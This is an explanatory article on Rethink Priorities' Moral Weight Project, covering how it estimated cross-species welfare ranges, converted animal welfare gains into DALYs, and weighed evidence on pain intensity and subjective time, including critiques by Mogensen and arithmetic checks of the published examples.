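# Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project: how it compared welfare across species

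## The question, the assumptions and the unit of comparison

The Moral Weight Project was an attempt to compare welfare across species, so that funders could judge spending on animals and spending on people on the same scale. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, ran it from May 2021 to February 2023. Bob Fischer, a philosopher at Texas State University, led it. The team asked how much welfare a pig, a chicken, a shrimp or a bee can have compared with a human. An individual's welfare is how well or badly things are going for that individual. The team produced estimates for 11 farmed species. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer loosely sums up the main finding as the claim that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much weaker than those humans can have.

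### Why funders wanted one unit

Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited money. Some of it goes to campaigns that press companies to stop keeping hens in cages, and some to programmes that save human lives, such as by handing out bed nets. A funder who wants to compare the two needs one unit for both. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* names three organisations, GiveWell, Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy, that already measured the human side in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy human life lost to death or illness. Health economists give each condition a severity between 0 and 1. A broken thigh bone is rated about 0.3, so a year with one counts as about 0.3 DALYs.

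Cost-effectiveness comparisons depend heavily on how one converts benefits to hens into this unit. Fischer (2023), in *How to Express Improvements in Animal Welfare in DALYs-averted*, quotes a 2016 estimate by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy that corporate campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If a year of chicken life counted as much as a year of human life, the campaigns would do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the top global health charities. Two later models with the same equal weighting put the multiple at roughly 5,000 and at 30,000 to 45,000. On Karnofsky's figure, the health charities would do more good per dollar only if a year of chicken life counted for less than a ten-thousandth of a year of human life. Because it was uncertain, Open Philanthropy kept separate budgets for animals and people, but someone still had to decide the size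 of each.

Fischer thinks there are two problems with scoring a hen's injuries directly on the human DALY scale. Most hens in conventional cages have fractures of the keel, the ridge of the breastbone, so a year in a cage might score at least 0.3, the score for a broken thigh bone in humans. That would make it about as bad as losing four months of healthy human life. The first problem is that the DALY measures health rather than welfare, and a grieving person can be in perfect health. Using the human score also means assuming that a hen with a broken bone is about as badly off as a human with one. Doubts about whether hens feel anything change the score relatively little, since even someone who puts the chance at only 0.6 would cut it by less than half. But if hens can realise far less welfare than humans, the right score might be 0.00003. The project set out to estimate how large this difference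 is, if there is one.

### When people ought to be indifferent

Some effective altruists already used a "moral weight discount", a factor that converted gains in animal welfare into DALYs. They thought the underlying question was at what point we should be indifferent between improving chickens' lives and saving a year of healthy human life. Rethink Priorities points out that this easily turns into the question of when people *are* indifferent. Researchers could answer that with a survey, by asking a few thousand people how many hens they would have to free from cages to justify giving up the year of human life, and averaging the answers. But a funder would learn from the average only how much the respondents care about chickens. People tend to care more about animals that are familiar and evolutionarily close to us, as the project team notes in *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies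 welfare comparisons* (2023), and that may have little to do with how the animals fare.

So the team asked when people *ought* to be indifferent. A full answer would need the right moral theory or, failing that, a way to act under uncertainty between moral theories, and probably a way to handle uncertainty about which way is right. The team instead made four assumptions and worked out what followed.

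Utilitarianism is the view that one ought to maximise expected utility. Utility here means welfare, as Rethink Priorities' Fischer confirmed to a reader. Unitarianism is the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, so a hen's welfare can't be discounted because she is a hen. Together, these views imply that a funder should be indifferent between two grants that add the same amount of welfare. The question about the value of hens then becomes how large a gain for hens equals the welfare in one year of healthy human life.

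Under hedonism, the comparison counts only valenced experiences, those that feel good or bad, because nothing else directly affects welfare. Friendship and knowledge matter only through the experiences they produce. Valence symmetry is the assumption that a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity change welfare by the same amount in opposite directions.

With all four in place, only one thing can still give a hen a different weight from a human, and that is how much welfare she is able to have. In general, a moral weight is the factor that converts a change in an animal's welfare into the unit used for human benefits. Given the assumptions, it is the animal's capacity for welfare, the total it could have over its life. Someone who rejects utilitarianism or unitarianism can still use the figures, but only as estimates of how well and how badly an animal's life can go. (How much hedonism matters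 to them is a separate argument, and Fischer gave it a post of its own.)

The introductory post does not defend the four assumptions, but Fischer argues for unitarianism in the journal article on DALYs. The rival view, hierarchicalism, which philosophers associate with Shelly Kagan, allows some individuals' welfare to matter more than others'. Fischer's main objection is that hierarchicalists count the same trait twice. If they say human welfare matters more because of some trait, such as a richer mental life, that trait may already explain why humans have more welfare at stake. Using it again to multiply the importance of that welfare needs a further reason, and Fischer thinks hierarchicalists have not given one. Hierarchicalists also have trouble ranking whole species, because for any trait that is supposed to place humans above chickens, or chickens above carp, some members of the higher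 group will lack it and some members of the lower group will have it.

This challenges hierarchicalists but doesn't quite refute them, because they could take the extra importance of human welfare as basic, much as unitarians take equality as basic. Fischer's practical argument may matter more to a funder. It sets the discount by asking how far people would discount the welfare of humans who lack the trait, or of dogs and cats. Fischer expects most people to accept only modest discounts, and a modest discount makes little difference to an advantage of several thousand times. That expectation is a guess about people's intuitions, for which Fischer cites no survey.

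### Buckets, ranges and lifespans

The project illustrates capacity for welfare with buckets. If welfare is like water, members of some species may be larger buckets than members of others. Under unitarianism, when a human and a hen lose the same amount of welfare, the two losses are equally bad. Capacity makes a difference only because an individual with more of it can gain or lose more welfare. If a human and a hen are both halfway down to the worst state they can be in, and the human's range is ten times the hen's, the human is losing ten times as much welfare, which is the only reason to help the human first.

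An individual's capacity for welfare is its welfare range multiplied by its lifespan. The welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare the individual can have at one time, expressed relative to a human's range of 1. Fischer (2023), in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates*, gives the example of an animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years and a human who lives for 80. The animal's capacity is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the human's is 1 × 80 = 80, so the animal has one sixteenth of the human's capacity. Reading the 0.5 as "two of these animals equal one person" would overstate the animal's capacity by a factor of eight.

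Most grant calculations don't need an animal's lifespan. A cage-free campaign changes how hens live over a fixed period, and the funder wants to know how much suffering it prevents in that period. The calculation therefore uses the welfare range, even though the project officially defines moral weight as the whole capacity for welfare, which also depends on lifespan. Neither number describes how an animal is actually doing, since a pig with a large range may feel neither very good nor very bad at a given moment.

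### Two symmetries and two meanings of "best"

Valence symmetry is the assumption that a pain takes away as much welfare as an equally intense pleasure adds. It differs from the assumption that an animal's welfare range is symmetrical around the neutral point, the welfare level that is neither good nor bad for the individual. Whether the range is symmetrical depends on which experiences the animal's body and brain can produce. Hens might be capable of pains nine times as intense as their most intense pleasures, and valence symmetry could still hold.

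Fischer assumes both, but is much less committed to the symmetrical range. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the posts appeared, Fischer said the team assumed it "purely to simplify the project", because it gives a lower bound for welfare, which is the number for the best state with a minus sign in front. In the journal article, Fischer adds that the assumption may bias the comparison against animals, because their worst states are plausibly worse than their best states are good.

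Rethink Priorities defines the "best" end of the welfare range in two ways. *The Welfare Range Table* uses the definition one would expect under hedonism, with the most intense good experience an individual can have at the top of the range and the most intense bad one at the bottom. It suggests that for pigs the range might run from full health on a farm sanctuary down to a botched slaughter. For converting into DALYs, however, Rethink Priorities sets the human "best" at the average welfare of an average human in full health, and the animal's "best" at the average for its own species in full health. The human average is well below what people can reach (Fischer's example of a peak is holding one's newborn child). Rethink Priorities uses the average because averting a DALY gives someone an ordinary healthy year, and an index based on peak experiences would overstate how much welfare such a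 year contains.

These definitions can give different ratios. The project's evidence, which comes from traits such as learning and decision-making, bears on how intense an animal's experiences can get, but the conversion requires a comparison between an ordinary healthy hen and an ordinary healthy person. The two ratios agree only if welfare in ordinary health is the same fraction of the peak in both species, and the posts contain no evidence that it is. In an invented example, if healthy humans average 20% of their peak and healthy hens average 40% of theirs, then a hen whose peak is a tenth as high as a human's has an ordinary healthy day a fifth as good.

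The lower end of the scale is a bigger problem. If the worst state is defined as the negative of the best, then the worst a pig can suffer is only as far below neutral as an ordinary healthy day is above it. A botched slaughter is surely further down than that. One reader of the introductory post had estimated that a hen in a conventional cage is 2.19 times as far below neutral as a fully healthy hen is above it. That estimate may be wrong, but the scale couldn't represent it even if it were right. In the estimates post, Rethink Priorities uses both meanings within one answer. It says that a range of 0.5 means an animal's best and worst experiences are half as intense as a human's, but it still defines the human's "best" as the average level in full health.

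### From a cage to an aviary, in DALYs

A funder also needs to know how far an intervention moves an animal within its welfare range. Animal welfare scientists use measures such as how long an animal protects an injury, its stress hormone levels, and how soon it resumes normal feeding. They compare these with measures from the same animal in other conditions, or from others of its species. Some comparisons between species are easy. A sow in a crate who cannot reach her piglets is worse off than a healthy chicken pecking at corn. But *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* notes that there is no agreed method for ranking a pig whose tail a farmer has just docked against a hen who has not eaten for eight hours, though both are badly off. The Moral Weight Project takes the within-species assessment as given and uses the welfare range to put it on a common scale.

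The worked example is a hen. Suppose that her welfare range is 10% of a human's. Suppose also that in a conventional cage she spends the year, on average, halfway between her neutral point and her worst state, and that in an aviary, a cage-free barn system, she is only a quarter of the way down. Fischer stresses that these numbers are for illustration. The calculation comes to

DALYs averted per hen per year = (share of her negative half recovered × size of her negative half) ÷ (human welfare in full health, measured from the neutral point).

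If the human range is 100 units, the hen's is 10, running from −5 to 5 if it is symmetrical. Moving to an aviary takes her from −2.5 to −1.25, a gain of 1.25 units. Fischer divides this gain by 100 in the introductory post, which gives 0.0125 DALYs, but by 50 in the later estimates post, which gives 0.025. Matching one year of healthy human life therefore requires 80 hens to spend a year in aviaries by the first calculation, or 40 by the second.

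| Case | Human range | Hen's range | Gain in units | DALYs per hen per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory post | 0 to 100 (implied) | −5 to 5 | 1.25 | 0.0125 |
| Later estimates post | −50 to 50 | −5 to 5 | 1.25 | 0.025 |
| Later post's lopsided hen, recomputed | 0 to 100 | −9 to 1 | 2.25 | 0.0225 |
| The same hen, with a symmetrical human range | −50 to 50 | −9 to 1 | 2.25 | 0.045 |

Each division is defensible given its assumption about the human range. The DALY framework has no states worse than death, so in effect a human's whole range lies above neutral. The introductory post follows the framework and compares the hen's negative 5 with a human positive range of 100. In the later post, Fischer assumes that the human range is also symmetrical, so its positive half is 50.

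"10% of a human's range" means different things in the two versions. If humans range from 0 to 100, the hen's best state is a twentieth as good as full human health, but if they range from −50 to 50, it is a tenth as good. Rethink Priorities explains its ranges as ratios between the intensities of experiences, which fits the second reading better, so 0.025 looks like the better answer to the example. The 2023 journal article nevertheless repeats 0.0125. On Rethink Priorities' site, one step of the later version gives 10% × 25% as 2.25% instead of 2.5%, but the final figure there is still 0.025.

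The estimates post also gives an example in which the hen's range is lopsided. Humans run from 0 to 100 and hens from −9 to 1, so the hen's range is still 10% of the human's. Rethink Priorities puts the value of the same move at 0.225 DALYs, against 0.025 in the symmetrical case. A quarter of 9 is 2.25 units, and 2.25 out of 100 is 0.0225, so the printed number seems to be ten times too large, which looks like a slipped decimal point. The comparison figure is also off, because it comes from a human range of −50 to 50. With humans at 0 to 100 in both cases, the lopsided range raises the value from 0.0125 to 0.0225, a factor of 1.8 rather than the factor of nine implied by the printed figures.

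If the size of the range and the share recovered are both fixed, skew can at most double the result. A hen who could only fare badly would have a range from −10 to 0, and a quarter of that is 2.5 units. Skew can matter more when a funder compares species directly. If one animal's range runs from −2 to 18 and another's from −9 to 1, the first has twice the range, but the second suffers far more at its worst. A forum reader raised a case of this kind, and Fischer agreed that finding each species' neutral point is important and "really hard". The project left that, and the welfare assessments themselves, to later work.

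### How the project developed

In 2020, Rethink Priorities published five reports on theories of welfare and moral status, two ways of estimating differences between species, the speed of subjective experience, flicker vision as a clue to that speed, and the intensity of pleasure and pain. In the first report, dated 17 May 2020, Rethink Priorities (2020) asked whether funders had overvalued mammals, or had wrongly treated all fish or all insects as alike. The Moral Weight Project started a year later, with unrestricted funding, to turn this research into numerical estimates.

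The results came out as a sequence of posts. The first went up on 30 October 2022, by the date in Fischer (2022), in *The moral weight project sequence*, and the estimates followed on 23 January 2023. Rethink Priorities' *Broadening our moral circles* lists nine posts in this order:

1. *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*
2. *The Welfare Range Table*, a literature review of over 90 traits in the 11 species
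3. *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, on how much depends on hedonism
4. *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*
5. *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems? If So, Should We Act Differently?*
6. *Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds*
7. *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, on how to react if some animals turn out to have roughly human welfare ranges
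8. *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates*
9. *If Adult Insects Matter, How Much Do Juveniles Matter?*

Oxford University Press then published a book version, *Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer, 2024), which is free to read online. Fischer edited it, with contributions from philosophers, neuroscientists, comparative psychologists and animal welfare scientists. Much of the book adapts the posts. Fischer says the basic method is unchanged, but that the book has better arguments for it and covers more of its limits.

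Rethink Priorities reports that funders have begun to use the work, and names Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews and recommends animal charities. According to its own pages, Animal Charity Evaluators used an adjusted version of the welfare ranges, alongside population figures and its staff's judgments, to score which groups of animals to prioritise. It has not used the ranges in all of its work. In a discussion under *Announcing ACE’s 2025 Charity Recommendations*, the organisation's team acknowledged a concern that its method applies human trade-offs between pains to animals without fully accounting for their smaller welfare ranges. The team kept the method for the year, while testing alternatives, to avoid large and possibly unwarranted shifts.

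The evidence of government interest is weaker. Rethink Priorities says American and Dutch government bodies are looking into possible uses of the work, but it does not name them or describe any decision that has changed.

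## Jason Schukraft's earlier reports on intensity and subjective time

The Moral Weight Project grew out of five reports that Jason Schukraft, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, wrote in 2020. The reports cover both capacity for welfare and moral status, the degree to which an individual's welfare counts. Because the later project assumed unitarianism, it mainly adopted Schukraft's work on capacity.

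### Judging whole animals or adding up traits

In Rethink Priorities' second report, Schukraft describes two ways of estimating capacity for welfare. In the holistic approach, experts or members of the public judge the animal as a whole. They might say how many chickens they would trade for one person, or how much of their own life they would give up for an extra life as another animal. Shelly Kagan, for example, wouldn't give up a day for an extra life as a fly, and concludes that a fly's life holds less than a ten-thousandth of the welfare in a human life.

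Answers of this kind vary widely. The blogger Scott Alexander surveyed 50 people, and the median respondent valued one human as much as 500 chickens or 35 pigs. When a reader repeated the survey with 263 people, the medians were 25 chickens and 5 pigs. Rethink Priorities then surveyed 490 people and found that one natural way of analysing the answers supported the high figures and another supported the low ones. Schukraft also suspects that irrelevant feelings drive many of these judgments. In another survey, people typically accepted killing rats and mice for medical research or pest control but objected to killing them for food, almost certainly because they disliked the idea of eating them.

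Schukraft prefers the atomistic approach, which builds the estimate trait by trait. Researchers first list the features that plausible theories of welfare treat as relevant. They then look for a proxy for each feature, an observable trait that gives indirect evidence of it, and search the scientific literature to score each animal. Schukraft imagined scoring about 30 features across about 30 orders of animals, and expected this to take 5,000 to 7,000 hours.

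Finding proxies is hard because the features that matter are vague. No single test captures general intelligence, for instance. Pigeons have beaten humans at recognising rotated symbols, a task from a standard IQ test. Comparing distant species is harder still. Titi monkeys are good at maintaining pair bonds and baboons at navigating dominance hierarchies, and it may not make sense to ask which is smarter. Journals also tend to prefer surprising results, so the literature may overstate what animals can do.

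Even with complete scores for bees and pigs, researchers would still have to weight the traits. How much self-control should count relative to sociability, for example, depends on which theory of welfare is right. Schukraft proposes weighting each trait by its importance within a theory and by the probability that the theory is true. Both numbers are judgments, so this approach still relies on intuition, but it makes the intuitions explicit so that other people can dispute them one at a time.

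### How intense an animal's experiences can get

An intensity range is the span from the mildest to the strongest valenced experiences a species can have. In Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species*, from October 2020, Schukraft measures it as the distance between the best experience and the worst. A species' possible range may differ from its common range. Suppose pigs and chickens can both reach −100 and +100, but pigs commonly range from −90 to 90 and chickens only from −10 to 10. If it costs ten times as much to move an animal one point outside its common range as inside it, money will usually do more good for pigs. The Moral Weight Project's welfare ranges are based on possible intensities, so they would not reflect this difference.

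Pain and pleasure probably evolved because they motivate animals to feed, mate and avoid injury, and help them learn and weigh one need against another. Schukraft infers that experiences that were always too faint to notice would motivate nothing, and that experiences that were always overwhelming would make it hard to decide anything. So no species is likely to have only extremely mild experiences. Schukraft uses this to argue against the activist Matt Ball, who wrote that an insect's most intense sensation would be "the palest hint of a feeling".

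One could answer that only the order of the experiences matters. If a bee's worst pain is the strongest thing it feels, the bee will avoid that pain above all else, however faint it would seem to a human. Schukraft replies that intensity and motivation normally go together. People in extreme pain want it to stop, and we would think something was wrong with a person who was desperate to avoid mild pain. He says anyone who thinks insects are different needs an evolutionary explanation. But his examples compare stronger and weaker feelings in humans, and Ball could accept all of them without accepting that equal motivation in a bee and a human means equal intensity. Even if Schukraft is right, a bee whose worst pain was a tenth as intense as a human's worst would be well within the limit.

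Evolutionary reasoning is less useful for ranking particular species. Predators prefer injured prey, so prey animals have evolved to show few signs of injury. They may feel less pain or just hide it better. Short-lived animals have less time to benefit from what they learn from pain, which might make them less sensitive to minor harms, though they would still need a strong warning of imminent death. Slow learners may need stronger pains to learn the same lesson, but Schukraft calls this entirely speculative.

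It is common to assume that cleverer animals can suffer more. Schukraft thinks cognitive sophistication is a bundle of separate abilities, many of which could either widen or narrow the intensity range:

- Memory and foresight let a person in pain expect it to end, but also let a person with migraines dread the next one.
- A human understands why a vaccination is worth the discomfort and a dog doesn't. But only a creature that can reason about fairness can feel a pain as an injustice, and people judge pains they think unfair to be more severe.
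- People who are better at ignoring distractions are less sensitive to pain in experiments, so an animal that can't direct its attention elsewhere may feel the pain more intensely.

The philosopher Sahar Akhtar suggests that animals with an intermediate sense of time may be worst off, because they can dread pain but can't look beyond it. Schukraft thinks this group could include many birds and mammals.

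Affective complexity, the variety and depth of an animal's emotions, more plausibly widens the range of intensity. Emotions like love or despair may be more intense than any physical feeling, and they can also combine with physical feelings, as when negative emotions make pain worse in humans. Schukraft cites a 2011 study in which people with severe depression lost about 80% of their wellbeing, nearly twice the loss from extreme pain or discomfort. That may partly be because depression affects so much of a person's life, so the study is weaker evidence that depression is more intense at any one moment. Some social emotions also soften bad experiences. Many mammals, as well as chickens and zebrafish, recover better from such experiences in company, though social animals can then suffer from isolation. Something like depression may not even require a large brain, since fruit flies consumed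 much less of a sweet reward after experimenters had shaken them for several days.

Schukraft concludes that humans and other mammals probably have similar intensity ranges. The brain regions involved in human pleasure and pain have counterparts in other mammals, with much the same chemistry, which suggests that mammals share a basic set of emotions. The cognitive differences may be larger, but nobody knows whether cognition widens the range overall. Similar ranges are therefore a better guess than a much wider human range, though evidence that cognition mostly widens or mostly narrows the range could change that conclusion. Schukraft doesn't extend the conclusion to birds, fish or insects, because scientists have studied them less and it is unclear how far analogies with humans hold for such distant relatives.

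Researchers have no good objective measure for comparing the intensity of experiences across species. Neuroscientists don't agree on which brain processes produce pleasure and pain even in humans, and the same behaviour can mean different things in different species. A mouse that urinates in a new place is marking it with scent, while a rat that does so is afraid. Researchers have developed scales for facial expressions of pain in rats, horses and piglets, and can measure how much food or work an animal will give up for a reward, but they can't convert one species' scores into another's. The most promising indicator is gamma activity, a fast brain rhythm that correlates with reported pain in humans and seems to correlate with pain in mice and rats, but so far nobody can use it to compare a rat's pain with a person's.

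### Subjective time

How bad a pain is also depends on how long it lasts. In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, Schukraft (2020) asks whether the same minute could feel longer to some animals than to others. The rate of subjective experience is how many subjective moments an individual has per unit of clock time. An animal with a high rate would see the world in slow motion. Schukraft treats the total badness of a pain as its intensity times its felt duration, so an animal with twice a human's rate would suffer twice as much in a minute of equally intense pain.

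Felt duration differs from judged duration, which is how long someone believes an experience lasted. A boring afternoon seems to drag, but people don't appear to move in slow motion. Schukraft thinks only felt duration changes how much an individual suffers. Someone who stubs a toe and immediately forgets it, for example, has still felt the pain.

People often say that time slowed down during a car crash or in combat. Some philosophers accept these reports as accurate, partly because this would help explain how people in danger act so quickly. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman tested people during a frightening fall and found that they overestimated how long the fall took but could not see faster flicker than usual. The researchers suggest that fear creates richer memories, which make the event seem longer afterwards.

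The evidence from behaviour is mixed. The smallest land mammals react about 17 times as fast as the largest, but many fast reactions are reflexes, like pulling a hand off a hot stove before feeling any pain. Birdsong is better evidence, since birds probably hear and produce it consciously, and zebra finches respond to details in each other's calls that humans can hear only in a slowed-down recording. Still, a native speaker can follow rapid speech that confuses a learner, and that doesn't mean time passes more slowly for the native speaker.

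Another hint comes from neurology. Grey parrots have about as many neurons as owl monkeys in a brain half the size, so signals travel shorter distances. Faster signals might mean faster experience, though Schukraft says this isn't guaranteed.

Schukraft estimated a chance of about 70% that species differ significantly in their rate of experience, meaning that some animals have a rate at least twice that of some others for at least half their waking lives. If they do, Schukraft thinks other animals' rates are unlikely to be more than ten times faster or slower than humans'. Several kinds of evidence suggest that songbirds and honeybees have two to ten times as many subjective moments per second as humans.

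### Flicker vision as a proxy

Scientists have measured the critical flicker-fusion frequency (CFF), the frequency at which a flashing light starts to look steady, in a wider range of animals than any other proxy. Schukraft collected values for 70 species. Humans, at about 60 Hz, have a higher CFF than roughly two-thirds of the animals studied.

| Animal | CFF in Hz | Ratio to human |
|---|---|---|
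| European eel | 14 | 0.23 |
| Trout | 27 | 0.45 |
| American crayfish | 53 | 0.88 |
| Human | 60 | 1 |
| Salmon | 72 | 1.20 |
| Common octopus | 72 | 1.20 |
| Chicken | 87 | 1.45 |
| Honeybee | 200 | 3.33 |

This order is nothing like a ranking by brain size, and trout and salmon are far apart though they are closely related. CFF also measures only vision, so it underrates animals that are active in the dark or rely on other senses, such as bats and rats. Fast vision may serve unconscious reflexes, as it probably does when a hummingbird steadies itself in flight. In Rethink Priorities' *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, Schukraft adds that evolution could explain the differences in CFF even if subjective time doesn't differ. Schukraft estimates a 40% chance that CFF roughly tracks subjective time, and only for animals that live in bright places,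 rely mainly on sight and behave flexibly.

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, says in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* that this research led Rethink Priorities to use CFF in its moral weights. Multiplying Schukraft's two credences gives 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, or a 28% chance that CFF matters. A simple adjustment then gives the CFF ratio a weight of 28% and assumes a human rate the rest of the time:

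expected rate = 0.72 + 0.28 × (animal's CFF ÷ human CFF).

For a chicken, the factor is 0.72 + 0.28 × 1.45 = 1.126, so each minute of a hen's pain would count for about 13% more. The hen who gained 0.025 DALYs from a year in an aviary would gain 0.028 instead. A honeybee's factor would be 1.65.

The formula makes some debatable assumptions. CFF might roughly track subjective time without being proportional to it. Species might also differ in subjective time in ways that CFF doesn't reveal, in which case the formula is wrong to give them all the human rate. Multiplying the two probabilities is also doubtful. If CFF tracks subjective time, species with very different CFFs must also differ in subjective time, so Schukraft's 40% may already include the 70%. The chance that CFF matters would then be 40%, and the chicken's factor would be 1.18.

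### Counting the rate only once

A welfare range describes a single moment, but the rate of experience matters only over a period of time. In the forum discussion of Schukraft's report, one reader worried about double counting. If an animal gets extra weight for living through more subjective time, and someone then adds up its welfare over all that subjective time, the extra time counts twice. The reader suggested simply replacing clock time with subjective time.

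Schukraft agreed that the rate shouldn't affect moral status, but thought it could affect capacity for welfare over a lifetime. If two species live equally long in clock time, the one with the faster rate has more welfare at stake. Schukraft was also willing to set aside capacity and apply the rate only to the welfare animals actually experience.

A funder can either multiply the hen's welfare range by 1.126 and count minutes by the clock, or leave the range alone and count each clock minute as 1.126 subjective minutes. Either method raises the value by 13%. Using both would count the adjustment twice and raise the value by 27%.

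The adjustment may be too large for another reason. In the report on intensity, Schukraft suggests that an animal with twice the rate might learn the same lesson from a pain half as intense. If evolution worked that way, the faster animal would suffer no more per minute than the slower one.

### Does felt duration matter?

All of this assumes that a pain is worse if it feels longer. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (*Noûs*, 2025), Mogensen argues that we have no good reason to believe this when intensity and clock time stay the same. We have only a vague idea of what felt duration is, so Mogensen considers two theories of it. Both seem plausible to Mogensen, but felt duration doesn't seem to matter in itself under either one.

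According to the cognitivist theory, an event feels long when a person's conscious thoughts speed up relative to what is happening around them. This fits car crashes, in which people often report racing thoughts. But faster thoughts don't in themselves make a burn worse. They might make it hurt more, but that would be a change in its intensity. The theory also does little to help interpret CFF, which measures perception, and it provides no unit for comparing the amount of thought in a bee and a human.

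According to the quantum theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. This fits the flicker evidence better. Mogensen argues that the number of frames can't be the basic measure of pain, because a mind without frames seems possible. An unbroken pain in such a mind might count as one experience however long it lasted, so if we counted experiences, eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second. We therefore need some other reason why more frames of pain are worse.

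Mogensen considers two such reasons. First, more frames might let an animal feel brief peaks of pain that would otherwise be averaged out. If the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity, those peaks would make the whole experience worse, but this wouldn't apply to a steady pain. Second, there might be tiny gaps of unconsciousness between frames. More frames would then make the pain worse, but only by filling more clock time with it, and only if the frames didn't get shorter. If each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, this can multiply the pain by at most 1 + *y*/*x*. With invented values of 30 and 10 milliseconds, the limit is 1.33, far below the honeybee's CFF ratio of 3.33.

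Many people think felt duration matters because of a thought experiment about simulated minds. Suppose a computer runs a conscious simulation of a woman's life twice, once over decades and once in under an hour. The two lives feel the same, so it seems they must contain the same amount of happiness and suffering. Mogensen disagrees, and asks us to imagine a very simple mind that feels a constant pain for one second, and then the same pain lasting two seconds. We can match every instant of the longer pain with an instant of the shorter one that feels exactly the same, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

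A commenter on the forum replied that slowing down a processor only lengthens the pauses between its steps, and that these pauses may matter no more than periods of unconsciousness. If so, the slow life would contain no more suffering than the fast one because both contain the same clock time of actual experience, so the example doesn't show that felt duration matters.

Schukraft argues by analogy with intensity. The strength of an electric shock matters only because of how bad the shock feels, so its duration should matter only because of how long it feels. In the forum post, Mogensen replies that the analogy only shows that we should measure the pain instead of the shock, and that we can still use a clock to time the pain. But in the working-paper version, *Welfare and felt duration* (2023), Mogensen gives some credence to the idea that neither felt duration nor clock time matters fundamentally.

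Mogensen accepts that a better theory of felt duration might exist, but thinks its defenders have to find it. Mogensen puts the chance of morally relevant differences in subjective time at 10–30%, compared with Schukraft's 70%. The estimate is lower because Mogensen doubts whether such differences matter, not whether they exist. If we use this range in the adjustment and keep the 40% for CFF, the chance that CFF matters falls from 28% to 4–12%. The increase for a chicken falls from 13% to 2–5%, and for a honeybee from 65% to 9–28%.

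## From animal traits to welfare range estimates

Before adjusting a welfare range for subjective time, the project team had to estimate the range. Schukraft had found no way to measure the intensity of an animal's experiences directly, so the team looked for indirect evidence. If hedonism is true and species differ in their welfare ranges, they must differ in the abilities that produce good and bad feelings. The team asked what functions such feelings serve, then looked for traits connected with those functions.

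Rethink Priorities drew on three theories of what feelings do. Cutter and Tye think feelings represent how good or bad something is for an animal's survival and reproduction. Ginsburg and Jablonka think feelings give an animal a common scale for making decisions, so that it can weigh food against danger. Damasio and Carvalho think feelings help animals learn what to repeat and what to avoid. On any of these views, an animal with more complex representations, harder decisions or a richer emotional life might have a wider range of feeling.

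The step from function to intensity is the weakest, because an animal could learn well even if all its feelings were faint. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that some of the traits may have little to do with welfare ranges. It kept them because each one matters on some version of hedonism or some theory of valence, and because nobody has an independent way to check which traits are informative.

### The Welfare Range Table

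Three philosophers and eight specialists in animal behaviour, fish, insects, animal welfare and veterinary medicine worked on the table. They covered over 90 traits in 11 species, or about a thousand trait-species pairs. The traits include parental care, anxiety-like behaviour and reversal learning, which is the ability to switch to a new response when the old one stops earning a reward. If nobody had studied a trait in a species, the reviewers looked for evidence from the species' family, then its order. They aimed to spend an hour on each pair but often spent two or three.

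Reviewers gave each pair of species and trait one of five grades, from "likely no" to "likely yes", with "unknown" in the middle. When the team checked the grades for consistency, it found that honeybees had a "lean yes" for transitive inference (working out that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C), while pigs had a "lean no". The reviewers had used different standards, so the team moved pigs up to "lean yes". People who had not done the original review for a species also rechecked 15% of its traits. They never changed a yes to a no or vice versa, though they moved a handful of unknowns to "lean yes". This is good evidence that the reviewers read the literature consistently, but it doesn't show whether the traits track how intensely an animal feels.

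Rethink Priorities found many unknowns, especially for invertebrates and for emotional traits, and very few negative results. Often researchers haven't been interested in a trait or don't know how to test for it. Positive results are also easier to publish, so researchers tend to study traits they already expect to find.

The gaps about emotions matter most if feelings add up, so that maximal pain plus shame is worse than maximal pain alone. If maximal pain takes up all of an animal's attention, the worst state of an animal that can't feel shame might be just as bad as that of one that can. Rethink Priorities doubts that feelings add up, but gives the idea enough credence to count the emotional traits.

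### The calculation

Laura Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how Rethink Priorities turned the grades into numbers. For each species and each model, the procedure is:

1. Draw a probability for each trait at random from the band that belongs to its grade. A pig's "likely yes" might come out as 0.83.
2. Use that probability to decide whether the animal has the trait in this run, and repeat the whole process 10,000 times.
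3. Add up the traits, giving five times the weight to those the team is confident matter.
4. Apply the model's formula to the sum. Do the same for a human, who by assumption has every trait, and divide the animal's score by the human's.
5. Adjust for CFF, using the 28% chance that it matters.
6. Multiply by the probability that the animal is sentient.

| Grade | Credence in the Welfare Range Table | Probability used in the simulation |
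|---|---|---|
| Likely no | 0–25% | 0–25% |
| Lean no | 25–50% | 25–50% |
| Unknown | 50% | 0 |
| Lean yes | 50–75% | 50–75% |
| Likely yes | 75–100% | 75–100% |

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are ten traits and two of them get the fivefold weight. A human scores 2 × 5 + 8 = 18. In one run, an animal has one of the heavy traits and four of the others, so it scores 5 + 4 = 9. Under a linear formula its welfare range is 9 ÷ 18 = 0.5. Under a cubic formula it is 9³ ÷ 18³ = 0.125. Multiplying by a chicken's CFF factor of 1.126 and a 0.9 probability of sentience changes these results to 0.51 and 0.13. The fourfold gap comes from the choice of formula, since the animal's traits are the same in both.

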